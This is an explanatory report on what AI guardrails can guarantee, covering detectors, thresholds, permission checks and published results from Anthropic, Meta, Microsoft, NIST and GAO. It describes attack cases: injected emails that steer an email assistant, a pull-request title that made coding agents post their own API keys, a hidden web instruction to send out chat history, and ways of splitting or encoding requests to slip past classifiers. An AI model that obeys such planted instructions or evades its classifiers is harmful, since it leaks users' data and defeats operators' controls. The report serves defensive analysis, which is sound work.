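# What AI guardrails can and cannot guarantee in security practice

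## What guardrails are, and what a guarantee would be

An AI guardrail is any mechanism that judges or steers what a language model reads or writes in order to prevent misuse. Language models are programs that generate text in response to text, and companies now connect them to mailboxes, document stores and other software that acts in the world. Guardrails exist because people can get a model to do things that neither its maker nor its owner intended, such as explaining how to commit a crime or handing over a confidential file. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) lists the common kinds: lists of banned phrases, classifiers trained to recognise harmful content, a second model that judges whether an output is acceptable and, for models that can act, a monitor that inspects each action and can stop the run. The written instructions that a company gives its model and the refusals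 that the maker trains into it are also guardrails.

Much of the current interest in guardrails comes from prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reported that it again tops the list of risks to language-model applications kept by OWASP, a nonprofit whose rankings many security teams use. Vendors sell guardrails against prompt injection, and buyers ask whether they work. A useful answer depends on where a guardrail sits in the system and what kind of claim its test results can support.

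### One request through an email assistant

A company assistant that reads incoming email, searches internal documents and can send email is an agent, meaning a model connected to tools so that its output causes actions. An employee might ask it to summarise what a supplier wrote this week, compare that with the contract and send the result to her manager.

Before she makes her request, the company has already written a system prompt, which contains standing instructions about the model's job, the tools it has and what it must leave alone. Written instructions are the easiest guardrail to add, and they can be phrased in many ways. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) tested several on email agents, including a warning that email is untrusted and must not override the user's task, a repeat of the user's request after the email, and markers that set the email apart. Microsoft (2025) goes further with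 a technique it calls Spotlighting, which changes the untrusted text itself, for instance by putting a special character between all the words. The system prompt then instructs the model not to follow instructions in text marked that way.

Two guardrails can check the employee's request before it reaches the model. A keyword or pattern filter is ordinary code that looks for banned phrases. An input detector is a separate classifier that labels the text safe or unsafe and can in principle catch phrasings nobody has listed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against relying on phrase-blocking because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways.

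The software around the model then searches the mailbox for the supplier's messages and the document store for the contract, and pastes what it finds below the request. This brings text written by someone outside the company into the system, so an input detector has more to check here than in the employee's own request. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is one such detector, trained on known injection techniques in several languages. It only flags suspected attacks, so the application must then block the text or take some other defensive step.

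The model then processes everything, and the guardrail at this stage is its own training. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They also train them to give the system prompt more weight than the user's messages, and the user's messages more weight than fetched text. A company that buys the model gets whatever refusals the developer trained into it.

The model outputs a tool call, a short structured text that names the email tool, a recipient and a message. Before ordinary software carries out the call, an output detector can examine the proposed action. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* tested one product that does this, LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck component. AlignmentCheck audits the agent's visible reasoning together with the action and blocks the action if it flags a problem. Finally, the assistant tells the employee that the summary has gone out, and an output detector can screen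 that reply too. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells filters for both prompts and responses, in categories including hate, insults and prompt attacks.

### How a detector turns text into a block

A detector is itself a model, often a very small one, that turns a text into a number. Prompt Guard, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has 86 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of the models it protects. In the classifiers that *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) examined, the last layer produces a value *z* of any size, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts it to a number between 0 and 1. A *z* of 0 becomes 0.5, and a *z* of 3 becomes about 0.95.

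Other detectors are language models that answer with a word. Llama Guard, for example, begins its answer with "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026) uses the probability of that first token as a score, which lets an operator tell an "unsafe" at 0.6 from one at 0.99. Scores of this kind can be crude. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found that the language-model scores in its tests took only 10 or 11 distinct values.

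The operator then picks a threshold, and the system blocks whatever scores at or above it. Some products show named levels instead of the score. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes filters that sort each text into four confidence levels, from "none" to "high", and let the customer choose how strict to be.

The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lower either, so choosing a threshold means trading missed attacks against false alarms. *Beyond Red-Teaming* compares two ways of choosing. One maximises the Youden index, which is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. This treats a percentage point of missed attacks as being as bad as a percentage point of false alarms, and few companies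 would weigh them equally. The other sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example. This guarantees that the detector catches every known example, however many false alarms result, but the next attack may score below the threshold.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. A company that receives 10,000 harmless emails a day would lose 500 of them to a detector with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. *TWGuard* reports from field experience that false positives can badly degrade the user's experience and raise maintenance costs, and somebody will eventually switch off a detector that annoys everyone. One remedy is to screen in two stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system Anthropic built for its Claude models, in which a probe that needs little computation scores every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more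 demanding classifier. The system refused 0.05 per cent of production queries and increased computation by 3.5 per cent, compared with 150 per cent for an earlier design that ran a full classifier on every exchange. Some of the refused queries may have been real attacks, so the refusal rate is not exactly the false-positive rate. But if nearly all the traffic was harmless, the false-positive rate cannot be much higher.

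### Counting successful attacks

Detection rates measure only the detector, while the attack success rate measures the whole system. It is the share of attacks, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches their goal. The rate depends heavily on whether one counts attacks or scenarios, and on how many attempts the attacker gets.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant, which consisted of a mailbox search, a model and a tool for sending email. The organisers tuned its detectors to keep false positives below 5 per cent. Contestants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message that its user had never asked for. An attempt succeeded only if the search retrieved the email, the defences missed it, and the model called the tool with the right recipient and content. In the first phase, contestants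 made about 371,000 submissions. About 180,000 were retrieved and went undetected, and about 7,200 of those triggered the tool. About 3,000 of these had the right recipient and content, so under 1 per cent of all submissions succeeded.

Success rates in the same contest are much higher when counted by team. On the level where contestants had to extract a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, 60 per cent of the teams that tried to beat the text classifier eventually did. The figure was 32 per cent against a language model acting as judge and 17 per cent against all the defences together. Across all levels, teams that succeeded made on average 89 submissions before their first success against the text classifier, and 506 against the judge. "Under 1 per cent" and "60 per cent" can therefore both be accurate summaries of one experiment. The per-submission figure is mostly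 useful for estimating how much noise a company should expect, while the per-team figure comes closer to measuring the risk from someone who keeps trying.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also reran the detectors on the roughly 25,000 first-phase attacks that had triggered the tool. Two versions of the text classifier flagged 60 and 68 per cent of them, and the judge flagged 99.4 per cent. None of these detectors raised a false alarm on a set of harmless synthetic emails, though real mail is messier and probably harder to classify.

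### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its maker's or operator's rules, as when an employee coaxes the company assistant into writing something vile. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions arrive in content such as an email or a web page, and the user is usually the victim. For example, a supplier's email might get the assistant to send out a contract. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, who misleads the model.

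People use the term "prompt injection" differently. Simon Willison, the developer who coined it, reserves it for cases where software joins trusted text to untrusted text (*Prompt injection*, a series of weblog posts, 2025). He therefore objected when NIST, the US standards agency, classified jailbreaking under direct prompt injection (Willison, 2024). The two can overlap, since a user who disguises a message as a system prompt is arguably doing both.

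The distinction matters for defence because jailbreaks and injections usually involve different kinds of request. A jailbreak typically asks for something objectionable in itself, which a classifier can learn to recognise. An injected request may be ordinary. For example, forwarding the latest sales figures is a normal task for an email assistant, and the only thing wrong with the request is who made it. Willison therefore warns buyers that a product trained on jailbreaks may stop those and let injections through. Prompt Guard has separate labels for the two, evidently because its makers saw the same problem. Even a detector built for injections struggles with email, because real work email is full of instructions, and Abdelnabi and colleagues found that many of their contestants' attacks read just like it.

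### One stream of instructions and data

A model cannot reliably check who wrote each part of its input. It receives the system prompt, the employee's request, the supplier's email and the contract as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

Developers use role tags to divide the sequence into system, user, tool and other parts, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes. The tags are supposed to set privilege. The model should give system prompts priority over user messages, and it should treat text from tools as information, never as instructions. But the tags are only more tokens in the same sequence, and any effect they have on the model comes from training. The paper cites earlier experiments in which moving instructions from one role to another often left the output unchanged.

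David C makes the same point from a security perspective. A model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions, which is why he thinks the popular comparison with SQL injection, an older attack on databases, is misleading. Every attempt to teach a model the difference adds a distinction to a system built without one.

This confusion can occur without an attacker. Willison describes someone who built a demonstration chatbot on the documentation for a piece of Willison's software and asked it for the meaning of life. The search step had to return something, so it fetched release notes that happened to contain a sample prompt about pretending to be a witty gerbil, and the chatbot answered as a gerbil.

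### A permission check, and two kinds of assurance

A permission check, by contrast, is a deterministic control, a rule that ordinary software enforces regardless of the model's output. For example, the company's mail server might accept messages from the assistant's account only when the recipient has a company address. Even if a hostile email took over the model completely and the model wrote a flawless call to send the contract to a competitor, the server would reject it. Microsoft likewise distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which can guarantee that a particular attack fails. It prefers deterministic defences where possible, but acknowledges that detecting injections deterministically is still an open research problem.

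A keyword filter is also ordinary software and just as predictable. It is a guardrail because the company wants to stop the manipulation behind the phrase, and blocking the phrase does not guarantee that. The mail rule checks for an outside address in the recipient field, which is very nearly the harm itself. The rule still has obvious gaps. The contract could go to the wrong colleague, and an assistant that has to write to customers could not work under the rule at all, so permission-based designs for such an assistant are more elaborate.

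The mail rule supports an assurance of the form "no attacker within these limits can do X". Here, no attacker who can only send email to the company can make the assistant send anything to an outside address. The assurance doesn't cover someone who steals an administrator's password or finds a bug in the mail server, but the maker would treat such a bug as a vulnerability and fix it. A security boundary, as security engineers use the term, is a line that untrusted parties can cross only through a flaw of that kind. David C writes that current language models enforce no such boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

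Test results for a guardrail support a different kind of assurance, that X happened in a certain percentage of these tests. When X depends on meaning, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* recommends writing requirements this way from the start, with a tolerated error rate, the pattern of use it applies to and the adversary it assumes, instead of demanding that a system never output X. In the second phase of the email contest, after the organisers had strengthened the defences, no submission got past all of them on GPT-4o-mini. But zero successes in *n* independent trials is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*, or 0.3 per cent after a thousand trials. Even that bound assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test.

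A guardrail can sometimes carry a mathematical guarantee, but its scope needs checking. In the simplest version of the technique Bista and colleagues use to calibrate detectors, an operator scores 999 harmless emails and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. If the next harmless email is like those 999, in the sense that every ranking of the 1,000 emails is equally likely, its chance of scoring above the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000. This holds however bad the detector is. In one test, with 2 per cent of emails in the target class, their calibration removed 25 false-positive reviews per 10,000 emails. The bound applies only to harmless mail. Unlike people who send harmless mail, an attacker may study the detector and rewrite messages until one gets through, and for attacks Bista and colleagues offer measurements but no bound.

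## Using AI for security and securing an AI system

The company with the email assistant might also buy an AI tool that reads its network alerts and picks out the ones that look like break-ins. That tool uses AI to protect the company, whereas keeping a hostile email from taking over the assistant protects the AI itself. Both jobs are called "AI security", but a company can do one well and neglect the other. The split between the security and AI professions adds to the confusion. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview* records practitioners' comments that specialists in the two fields share little training and use different terms.

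### NIST's three focus areas

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), known as the Cyber AI Profile, is draft guidance for organisations that already have a security programme. Its three focus areas separate the two jobs and add a third. "Secure" covers protecting the AI systems a company uses, "Defend" covers using AI in the company's own cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers withstanding attackers who use AI. The email assistant falls under Secure and the alert reader under Defend. A phishing email that a criminal wrote with a chatbot falls under Thwart, even if the company it targets uses no AI.

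| | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Models, agents, prompts and data, and the systems they rely on | The company's networks, computers and accounts | Staff and systems, with or without AI |
| Who attacks | Anyone who can get text or data into the AI system | Intruders of any kind, including those who try to fool the AI tool | Attackers who use AI themselves |
| Who is responsible | The owner of the AI application, with the security team | The security team, with a named person for automated actions | The security team and whoever trains the staff |
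| How to test it | Attack the application and count successes | Compare the tool's verdicts with the truth | Rehearse AI-assisted attacks and time the response |

In the row on responsibility, Megas and colleagues want a human to answer for what an AI system does but leave each organisation to decide who, which is one sensible arrangement.

Their draft works through the 106 outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing security risks, and notes what AI changes about each one in each focus area. The same outcome can require different work in different areas. For example, one outcome is reviewing how well the organisation manages risk. Under Defend, that means measuring an AI tool's precision (the share of flagged items that really are attacks), its recall (another name for the detection rate) and how often people override it. Under Secure, Megas and colleagues add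 nothing specific to AI. A tool could do well on all the Defend measures and still follow an attacker's instructions, so a company needs to test for that separately.

The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft. NIST planned to release a fuller draft in 2026, but in mid-November the December text was still the only one on the project's website, now called *Cyber SI Profile* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). NIST had received more than 1,400 comments and was still reviewing them.

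NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) suggests what will change in the draft. NIST would prefer to drop the three priority levels, partly because a hospital and a shop have different priorities. It would also replace the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which marks the outcomes where AI seems to change nothing. Commenters found the phrase ambiguous and worried that it hid real differences. One option was a longer definition with a reminder to protect AI components, their connections to other systems, and the channels through which AI acts. NIST preferred a shorter definition without the reminder, which seems unfortunate because an agent does most of its damage through those channels.

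Guardrails help a company least under Thwart, because the company doesn't control the AI that attackers use. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes a typical incident. In February 2026 an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack on devices, some of which had weak passwords and no second login step. Better guardrails on those services might have slowed the attacker down. The victims had no say in those guardrails, but they could have turned on the second login step. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, expect AI to favour attackers in the near term because it reduces the time, expertise and effort an attack takes.

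### What AI tools do for defenders

AI is also useful to defenders. GAO found that they use it to analyse network traffic, find vulnerabilities in source code and quickly process large amounts of network information. Generative AI also lets a scanning tool account for newly known vulnerabilities and current network activity. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says more tentatively that overstretched security teams "may be able to" use such tools to detect threats, fix vulnerabilities and respond to incidents.

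The main weakness of AI security tools is the lack of evidence about how well they work. GAO found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defence. It also reports that AI security tools are difficult to test and that defenders lack data and guidance on using them. A buyer comparing two products therefore has no common standard and may have little information beyond each vendor's own figures. GAO based its conclusions on published literature, interviews and a multi-day meeting of experts, so they are better evidence of how defenders use the tools than of how much the tools help. The experts also identified cost, a shortage of AI skills, poor data and the difficulty of fitting new tools into existing systems as problems.

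GAO lists 16 policy options, which it presents as a menu and not as recommendations. Several of them treat the output of an AI security tool as something to check:

- Validate the tool's output before and during deployment.
- Require a human to authorise any consequential action that the AI initiates.
- Keep a deterministic fallback, such as rule-based tools or manual procedures, for critical functions in case the AI fails.
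- Restrict autonomous and unpredictable AI in consequential functions until someone has certified it.

When an AI tool reads security alerts, an analyst could approve each decision to disconnect a server, and the old rule-based alerts could keep running. These measures limit the harm from the tool's mistakes equally well whether or not an attacker caused them.

### A guardrail is both a defence and a target

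A detector that screens the assistant's email is an AI tool for defence, so it falls under Defend. A separate GAO report on the misuse of generative AI lists this use among the countermeasures NIST has identified.

The detector is also an AI system, and it reads text that attackers may have written, so it falls under Secure as well. The company should ask the same questions about the detector as about the assistant, such as who can send it text, who can change its settings and what happens when it stops working. The company should also ask how the vendor trained the detector. Participants in NIST's working sessions wanted to know this about third-party tools generally.

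Megas and colleagues want organisations to protect the actions of AI defence tools against invented output, drift (the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change) and manipulation by attackers. They suggest human checks and confidence thresholds, so that the tool acts only when its output is reliable enough. Confidence thresholds work best against mistakes that no attacker has caused. An attacker who has found a way to fool the model may well get it to give a wrong answer with high confidence, so human checks matter more against attacks.

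The harm a compromised guardrail can do depends on what it is connected to. If it only returns a score, an attacker can make it miss an attack or block harmless mail. If it can also lock accounts, delete messages or read passwords, the attacker may be able to do those things too. A company can therefore make a guardrail safer by giving it fewer permissions.

### "We run AI security tools, so our AI is secure"

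Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review looks for security flaws in code on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and propose changes to it through pull requests. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* describes how Aonan Guan, working with colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, put a malicious instruction in the title of a pull request. The tool then posted a comment containing its own API key, which works like a password for a paid service. The same attack worked on coding agents from Google and GitHub.

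According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, GitHub can start AI agents automatically whenever someone opens a pull request, so the victims didn't have to click on anything. The researchers who demonstrated the attack didn't need their own server either, because they received the stolen keys through GitHub. Their success on each tool shows only that the attack is possible, not how often it works, though an attacker needs to succeed only once to get a key.

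Microsoft (2026) describes the general weakness. An AI code reviewer's prompt includes the proposed change and its title, description and comments, some of which outsiders can write. The surrounding software then acts on the model's output. In more advanced setups, the same agent can also change files and open pull requests. A reviewer could find every vulnerability in the code and still leak its key, because finding bugs is a different ability from resisting instructions in the text it reads.

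Using AI for security does not necessarily secure an organization's AI systems, and each new AI security tool is another system to secure. GAO warns that generative AI can expand the attack surface, meaning the places where an attacker can try to get in. An AI tool that reads network alerts may also miss a hijacked AI assistant sending out a contract from its usual account, because the message can look like ordinary traffic.

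The belief is partly true, because a tool that monitors the company's AI systems can catch attacks on them. Megas and colleagues describe Secure and Defend as supporting each other for this reason. A company needs to know which tool, if any, monitors each AI system's inputs and actions. Even listing the AI systems can be hard. Participants in NIST's sessions reported trouble identifying where AI is embedded in products.

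### Who is responsible for what

An application like the email assistant usually involves a provider that trains the model, a platform that hosts it and sells tools for it, and a company that deploys it. One firm can fill several of these roles, as Anthropic did when it built a code reviewer on its own model.

No general standard settles how model developers, deployers and users should divide security work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which covers a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, lists clarifying their responsibilities among the areas for future work. No independent survey seems to have measured how often companies leave these responsibilities undefined. The closest evidence comes from NIST's working sessions on the Profile, where participants described a tension between adopting AI quickly and not knowing who is responsible for the risk. People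 who attend such sessions probably think about security more than most, so the problem may be worse elsewhere.

A workable rule is that whoever can change a part of the system should answer for it:

- **The provider** is the only party that can retrain the model, so it answers for the model's refusals and its resistance to injection. This work never ends, because people keep finding new ways to manipulate generative AI, and GAO says that developers will need to keep monitoring and fixing vulnerabilities.
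- **The platform** answers for keeping customers' data apart and for making its filters work as described. It often leaves important choices to the customer, such as the strictness of AWS's filters or the response to a Prompt Shields alert.
- **The deploying company** decides which mailboxes and documents the assistant can read, which tools it can use and whom it can write to. These decisions largely determine how much damage a successful injection can do.

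The leaked key shows how these duties overlap. The model followed a stranger's instruction, and its provider could train it to resist such instructions. The tool's maker could remove its access to the key or its ability to post it. The project's owner can choose whether the tool runs on pull requests from strangers. Any one of these measures might have prevented the leak, so each party can easily assume that another has taken care of it.

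### "The provider's guardrails cover our application"

Providers' guardrails do not reliably stop even the requests they are designed to refuse. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes covert tests in which investigators used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans. Dille (2026) reported in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that the guardrails on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to prevent this. Helping to plan a terrorist attack is clear misuse, and providers have strong reasons to block it.

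The tests are limited evidence about a company's own application, because GAO's investigators used the public platforms and a business may add its own filters or instructions. The investigators' attempts were also closer to jailbreaks than to the injections that threaten the email assistant.

A better reason to doubt the belief is that the provider doesn't know the company's rules. It can train a model to refuse to help with terrorism because that is wrong for every customer. But it can't know that this company may send contracts to its lawyers and not to its suppliers, or that a certain folder is confidential. A model that refused to forward any contract would be useless to most customers, so the provider has to let the model forward contracts. Even though Anthropic made both the code reviewer and its model, the reviewer leaked its key.

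The provider's guardrails cover some of the risks of an AI assistant. They apply to every company using the model, with no extra work on its part, and a provider that sees attacks on many companies can improve the model for all of them. To find the risks it must handle itself, a company can list the things its assistant must never do and ask which of them the provider could recognise as wrong without knowing anything about the company. The provider could recognise abuse written to a customer, but it would not know that last month's sales figures were going to the wrong person, so the company has to prevent that itself.

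## The case for guardrails as a measured layer of defence

The companies that build guardrails mostly accept that some attacks will get through. They argue that a guardrail is still worth having if it stops a large, measured share of attacks with tolerable drawbacks, and if other defences remain when it fails. Anthropic and Meta have published enough about their systems for outsiders to assess that argument. Anthropic's system guards against harmful content, while Meta's system guards mainly against prompt injection.

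### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic built its classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) defines these as methods that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field, such as chemical weapons. An amateur trying to make a weapon would need correct help with many steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. A model that occasionally gives a harmful answer is therefore much less useful to an amateur than one whose safeguards no longer work.

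The classifiers learn from examples that Anthropic generates from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for instance, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. Generating the examples takes four steps:

1. A model without refusal training writes questions in every category, harmful and harmless.
2. The same model answers the questions, and another model discards any refusals.
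3. Automated rewriting multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques.
4. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and generates new attacks, which join the training data.

Anthropic also adds a pool of ordinary harmless text. Without enough harmless examples, the classifiers refuse too much.

One classifier scores the user's message, and a second scores the answer as the model writes it, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. After each token *t*, the output classifier gives a probability *p*ₜ that the complete answer will be harmful. In training, the penalty at every token is −log *p*ₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *p*ₜ) for a harmless one, so the classifier does best by predicting early whether the answer will be harmful. As training goes on, the highest probability so far in the answer gradually replaces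 *p*ₜ. This matches how the system works in use, where it stops the answer once a score crosses the threshold and later text cannot reverse that decision.

Anthropic tested two versions, whose results are easy to confuse. It invited 405 people to attack the first, a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

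The second version needed less computation and was much less strict, and it covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it on automatically generated jailbreak attempts, after removing any that failed even on a model without refusal training. The share that succeeded fell from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. The refusal rate on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and computation rose by 23.7 per cent. The extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, so they affect chemists and their students more.

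### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to answer in coded language that a classifier reading only the answer could not interpret. *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore introduces an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. Paid testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. A vulnerability counted as serious if testers could use it to get at least half the usual detail on more than five of eight test questions.

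In the production version, the exchange classifier checks only the traffic that scores high enough on the first-stage probe, about 5.5 per cent of the total. The probe needs almost no extra computation because it is a weighted sum of values that the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer. The system then combines the two raw scores as 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier). The combination works better than either part alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

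The paper gives computation as a percentage of what the older classifiers used, so its 3.5 per cent figure for the production version is not a share of the guarded model's own computation. If the older classifiers added about 23.7 per cent to that computation, as in the 2025 study, the new ones add less than 1 per cent. The refusal rate of 0.05 per cent comes from a month-long trial on live traffic.

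In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the production version, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the older system's rate, they would have found three or four serious vulnerabilities in that many attempts. The lower number is encouraging, but it could be partly luck, and Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between the earlier and later tests.

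### Meta's LlamaFirewall

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's system as a final layer of defence for agents. The system is free to download and combines several scanners, which Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* describes.

| Component | What it inspects | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | User messages and fetched content | Explicit attempts to override the model's instructions |
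| AlignmentCheck | The agent's reasoning, tool calls and output | Departures from what the user asked for |
| CodeShield | Code that the agent writes | Insecure patterns, whether or not an attacker caused them |
| Custom scanners | Inputs, plans or outputs | Phrases or behaviour that the developer specifies |

Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of a holiday-planning agent that reads a review site where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the user's chat history to another server. Prompt Guard 2 scans the page first, and if it flags the text, the system drops the page. If Prompt Guard 2 misses the instruction, the agent may start summarising the chat. AlignmentCheck, which uses a large language model to compare the agent's behaviour with the user's request, may then stop the run before any data leaves.

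Prompt Guard 2 flags only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. In the model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta says it dropped the first version's separate label for injections because that target was too broad to be useful. An email that politely asks an assistant to forward a contract doesn't explicitly override anything, so AlignmentCheck has to catch it.

On Meta's private test set, Prompt Guard 2 detected 97.5 per cent of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, up from 21.2 per cent for the first version. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of the LlamaFirewall research, reports that AlignmentCheck detected 83 per cent of attacks on a proprietary dataset at a false-positive rate of 2.5 per cent. In Meta's tests on AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing attacks on agents, 17.6 per cent of attacks succeeded with no defence, 3.3 per cent with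 Prompt Guard 2 and 1.7 per cent with LlamaFirewall.

These figures give a rough idea of what a second layer adds. Suppose AlignmentCheck missed 17 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo, as it did on the proprietary dataset, and its misses were independent of Prompt Guard 2's. About 0.6 per cent of attacks would then have succeeded (3.3 × 0.17). The actual figure was almost three times as high. Attacks that get past one layer may be more likely to get past the other, although the difference between the datasets could also explain the gap.

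AgentDojo may also be too easy. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) placed a simple firewall between an agent and its tools, which reduced the attack success rate to zero, or to the lowest possible value, on AgentDojo and three other public benchmarks. AgentDojo therefore probably contains few hard attacks, and a low attack success rate on it is weak evidence that a defence would stop a determined attacker.

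### Why use a filter that misses attacks?

Defence in depth means arranging several imperfect defences so that an attack has to beat all of them. Sharma and colleagues compare their layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. They reran a sample of the prompts people had used against the prototype. With only trained refusals in place, 14 per cent of these prompts succeeded. An input classifier cut this to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5 per cent.

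Adding layers also has drawbacks. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* lists false alarms, delays and the work of maintaining several defences. Two detectors with false-positive rates of 1 and 2.5 per cent could together flag up to 3.5 per cent of harmless items. A new layer is most likely to be worth adding if it catches what the others miss.

Filters do best against known attacks, which careless attackers can copy. Meta describes Prompt Guard 2 as reliable against widely used injection techniques. Several famous universal jailbreaks that still work on models without classifiers were not among the successful attacks on Anthropic's prototype. The people who made progress had to find new methods, such as rewording a harmful question until it seemed innocent.

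A new attack takes time to find, and it may make the model's answers less useful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a test of two attacks that disguise both the request and the answer. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 per cent, but it scored 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under the other. Someone who evades the classifiers may therefore end up with a much less capable assistant. The size of the drop depended on the attack, though, and a better disguise might lower the score by less than either of these did.

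A partial defence can matter a great deal when the attacker needs many answers. The most successful tester of Anthropic's prototype got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Suppose a weapons project has ten steps, each needing a detailed answer, and the attacker has an independent 60 per cent chance at each. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Sharma and colleagues use a slightly more complex version of this model, which they call illustrative. Attackers who can retry, or look up the missing steps elsewhere, will have better odds than this. The calculation also doesn't apply to a universal jailbreak, since the same method would work for nearly every step.

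Guardrails also produce records. Microsoft sends Prompt Shields alerts to the same portal as its other security alerts, so a security team can see whether a suspicious email is part of a larger attack. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts, as many teams in the LLMail-Inject contest did, would give a company plenty of warning if the flagged emails all came from one sender. Attackers can avoid this by using many accounts, or by practising on their own computers against a publicly available detector such as Prompt Guard 2.

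Developers can usually change a filter faster than they can retrain a large model. Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate new training data from it. Sharma and colleagues used this method to fix weaknesses during development without collecting examples by hand. A developer using LlamaFirewall can add a text pattern or a short written instruction. In Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall*, Meta engineer Sahana Chennabasappa compares the system to Snort, a tool for detecting network intrusions, and hopes that users will share rules against new attacks. Developers can respond quickly only after someone has noticed the new attack, which is another reason to keep good records.

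The makers' case for guardrails is strongest when the text itself is harmful. A mail server can block messages to outside addresses without reading them, but no permission check can distinguish a chemistry lesson from instructions for a weapon. The main alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Sharma and colleagues point out that attempts to make a trained model forget something often remove only part of it, and that filtering the training data is hard to adjust when a new threat appears. If the public can use a model that already has the knowledge, a filter may be the only control left.

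This argument is much weaker for prompt injection. Chennabasappa and colleagues justify LlamaFirewall partly on the grounds that the risks agents face have no deterministic solutions. But Microsoft already uses deterministic controls against some of the consequences, such as limiting which files its Copilot assistant can read and blocking known ways of leaking data. An email assistant's owner can do something similar, so a filter is rarely the owner's only option.

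### What the makers disclaim

The makers are fairly open about these limits. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the company's first system found one universal jailbreak, and that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Anthropic also uses classifiers to scan all untrusted content its browser agent reads for prompt injections. Its *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* calls a 1 per cent attack success rate a "meaningful risk", even though the simulated attacker got 100 attempts in each test environment.

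Meta warns that attackers may design prompts to get past Prompt Guard 2, and that the model's accuracy depends on the application. The licence provides the model "as is", without warranties, and makes users solely responsible for deciding whether it suits their purpose. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe AlignmentCheck as still experimental.

Microsoft advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed and says no single defence is sufficient. In an earlier version of its *Prompt Shields* documentation, Microsoft lists eight languages in which it trained and tested the detector. It warns that quality may vary in other languages and tells customers to do their own testing in every case.

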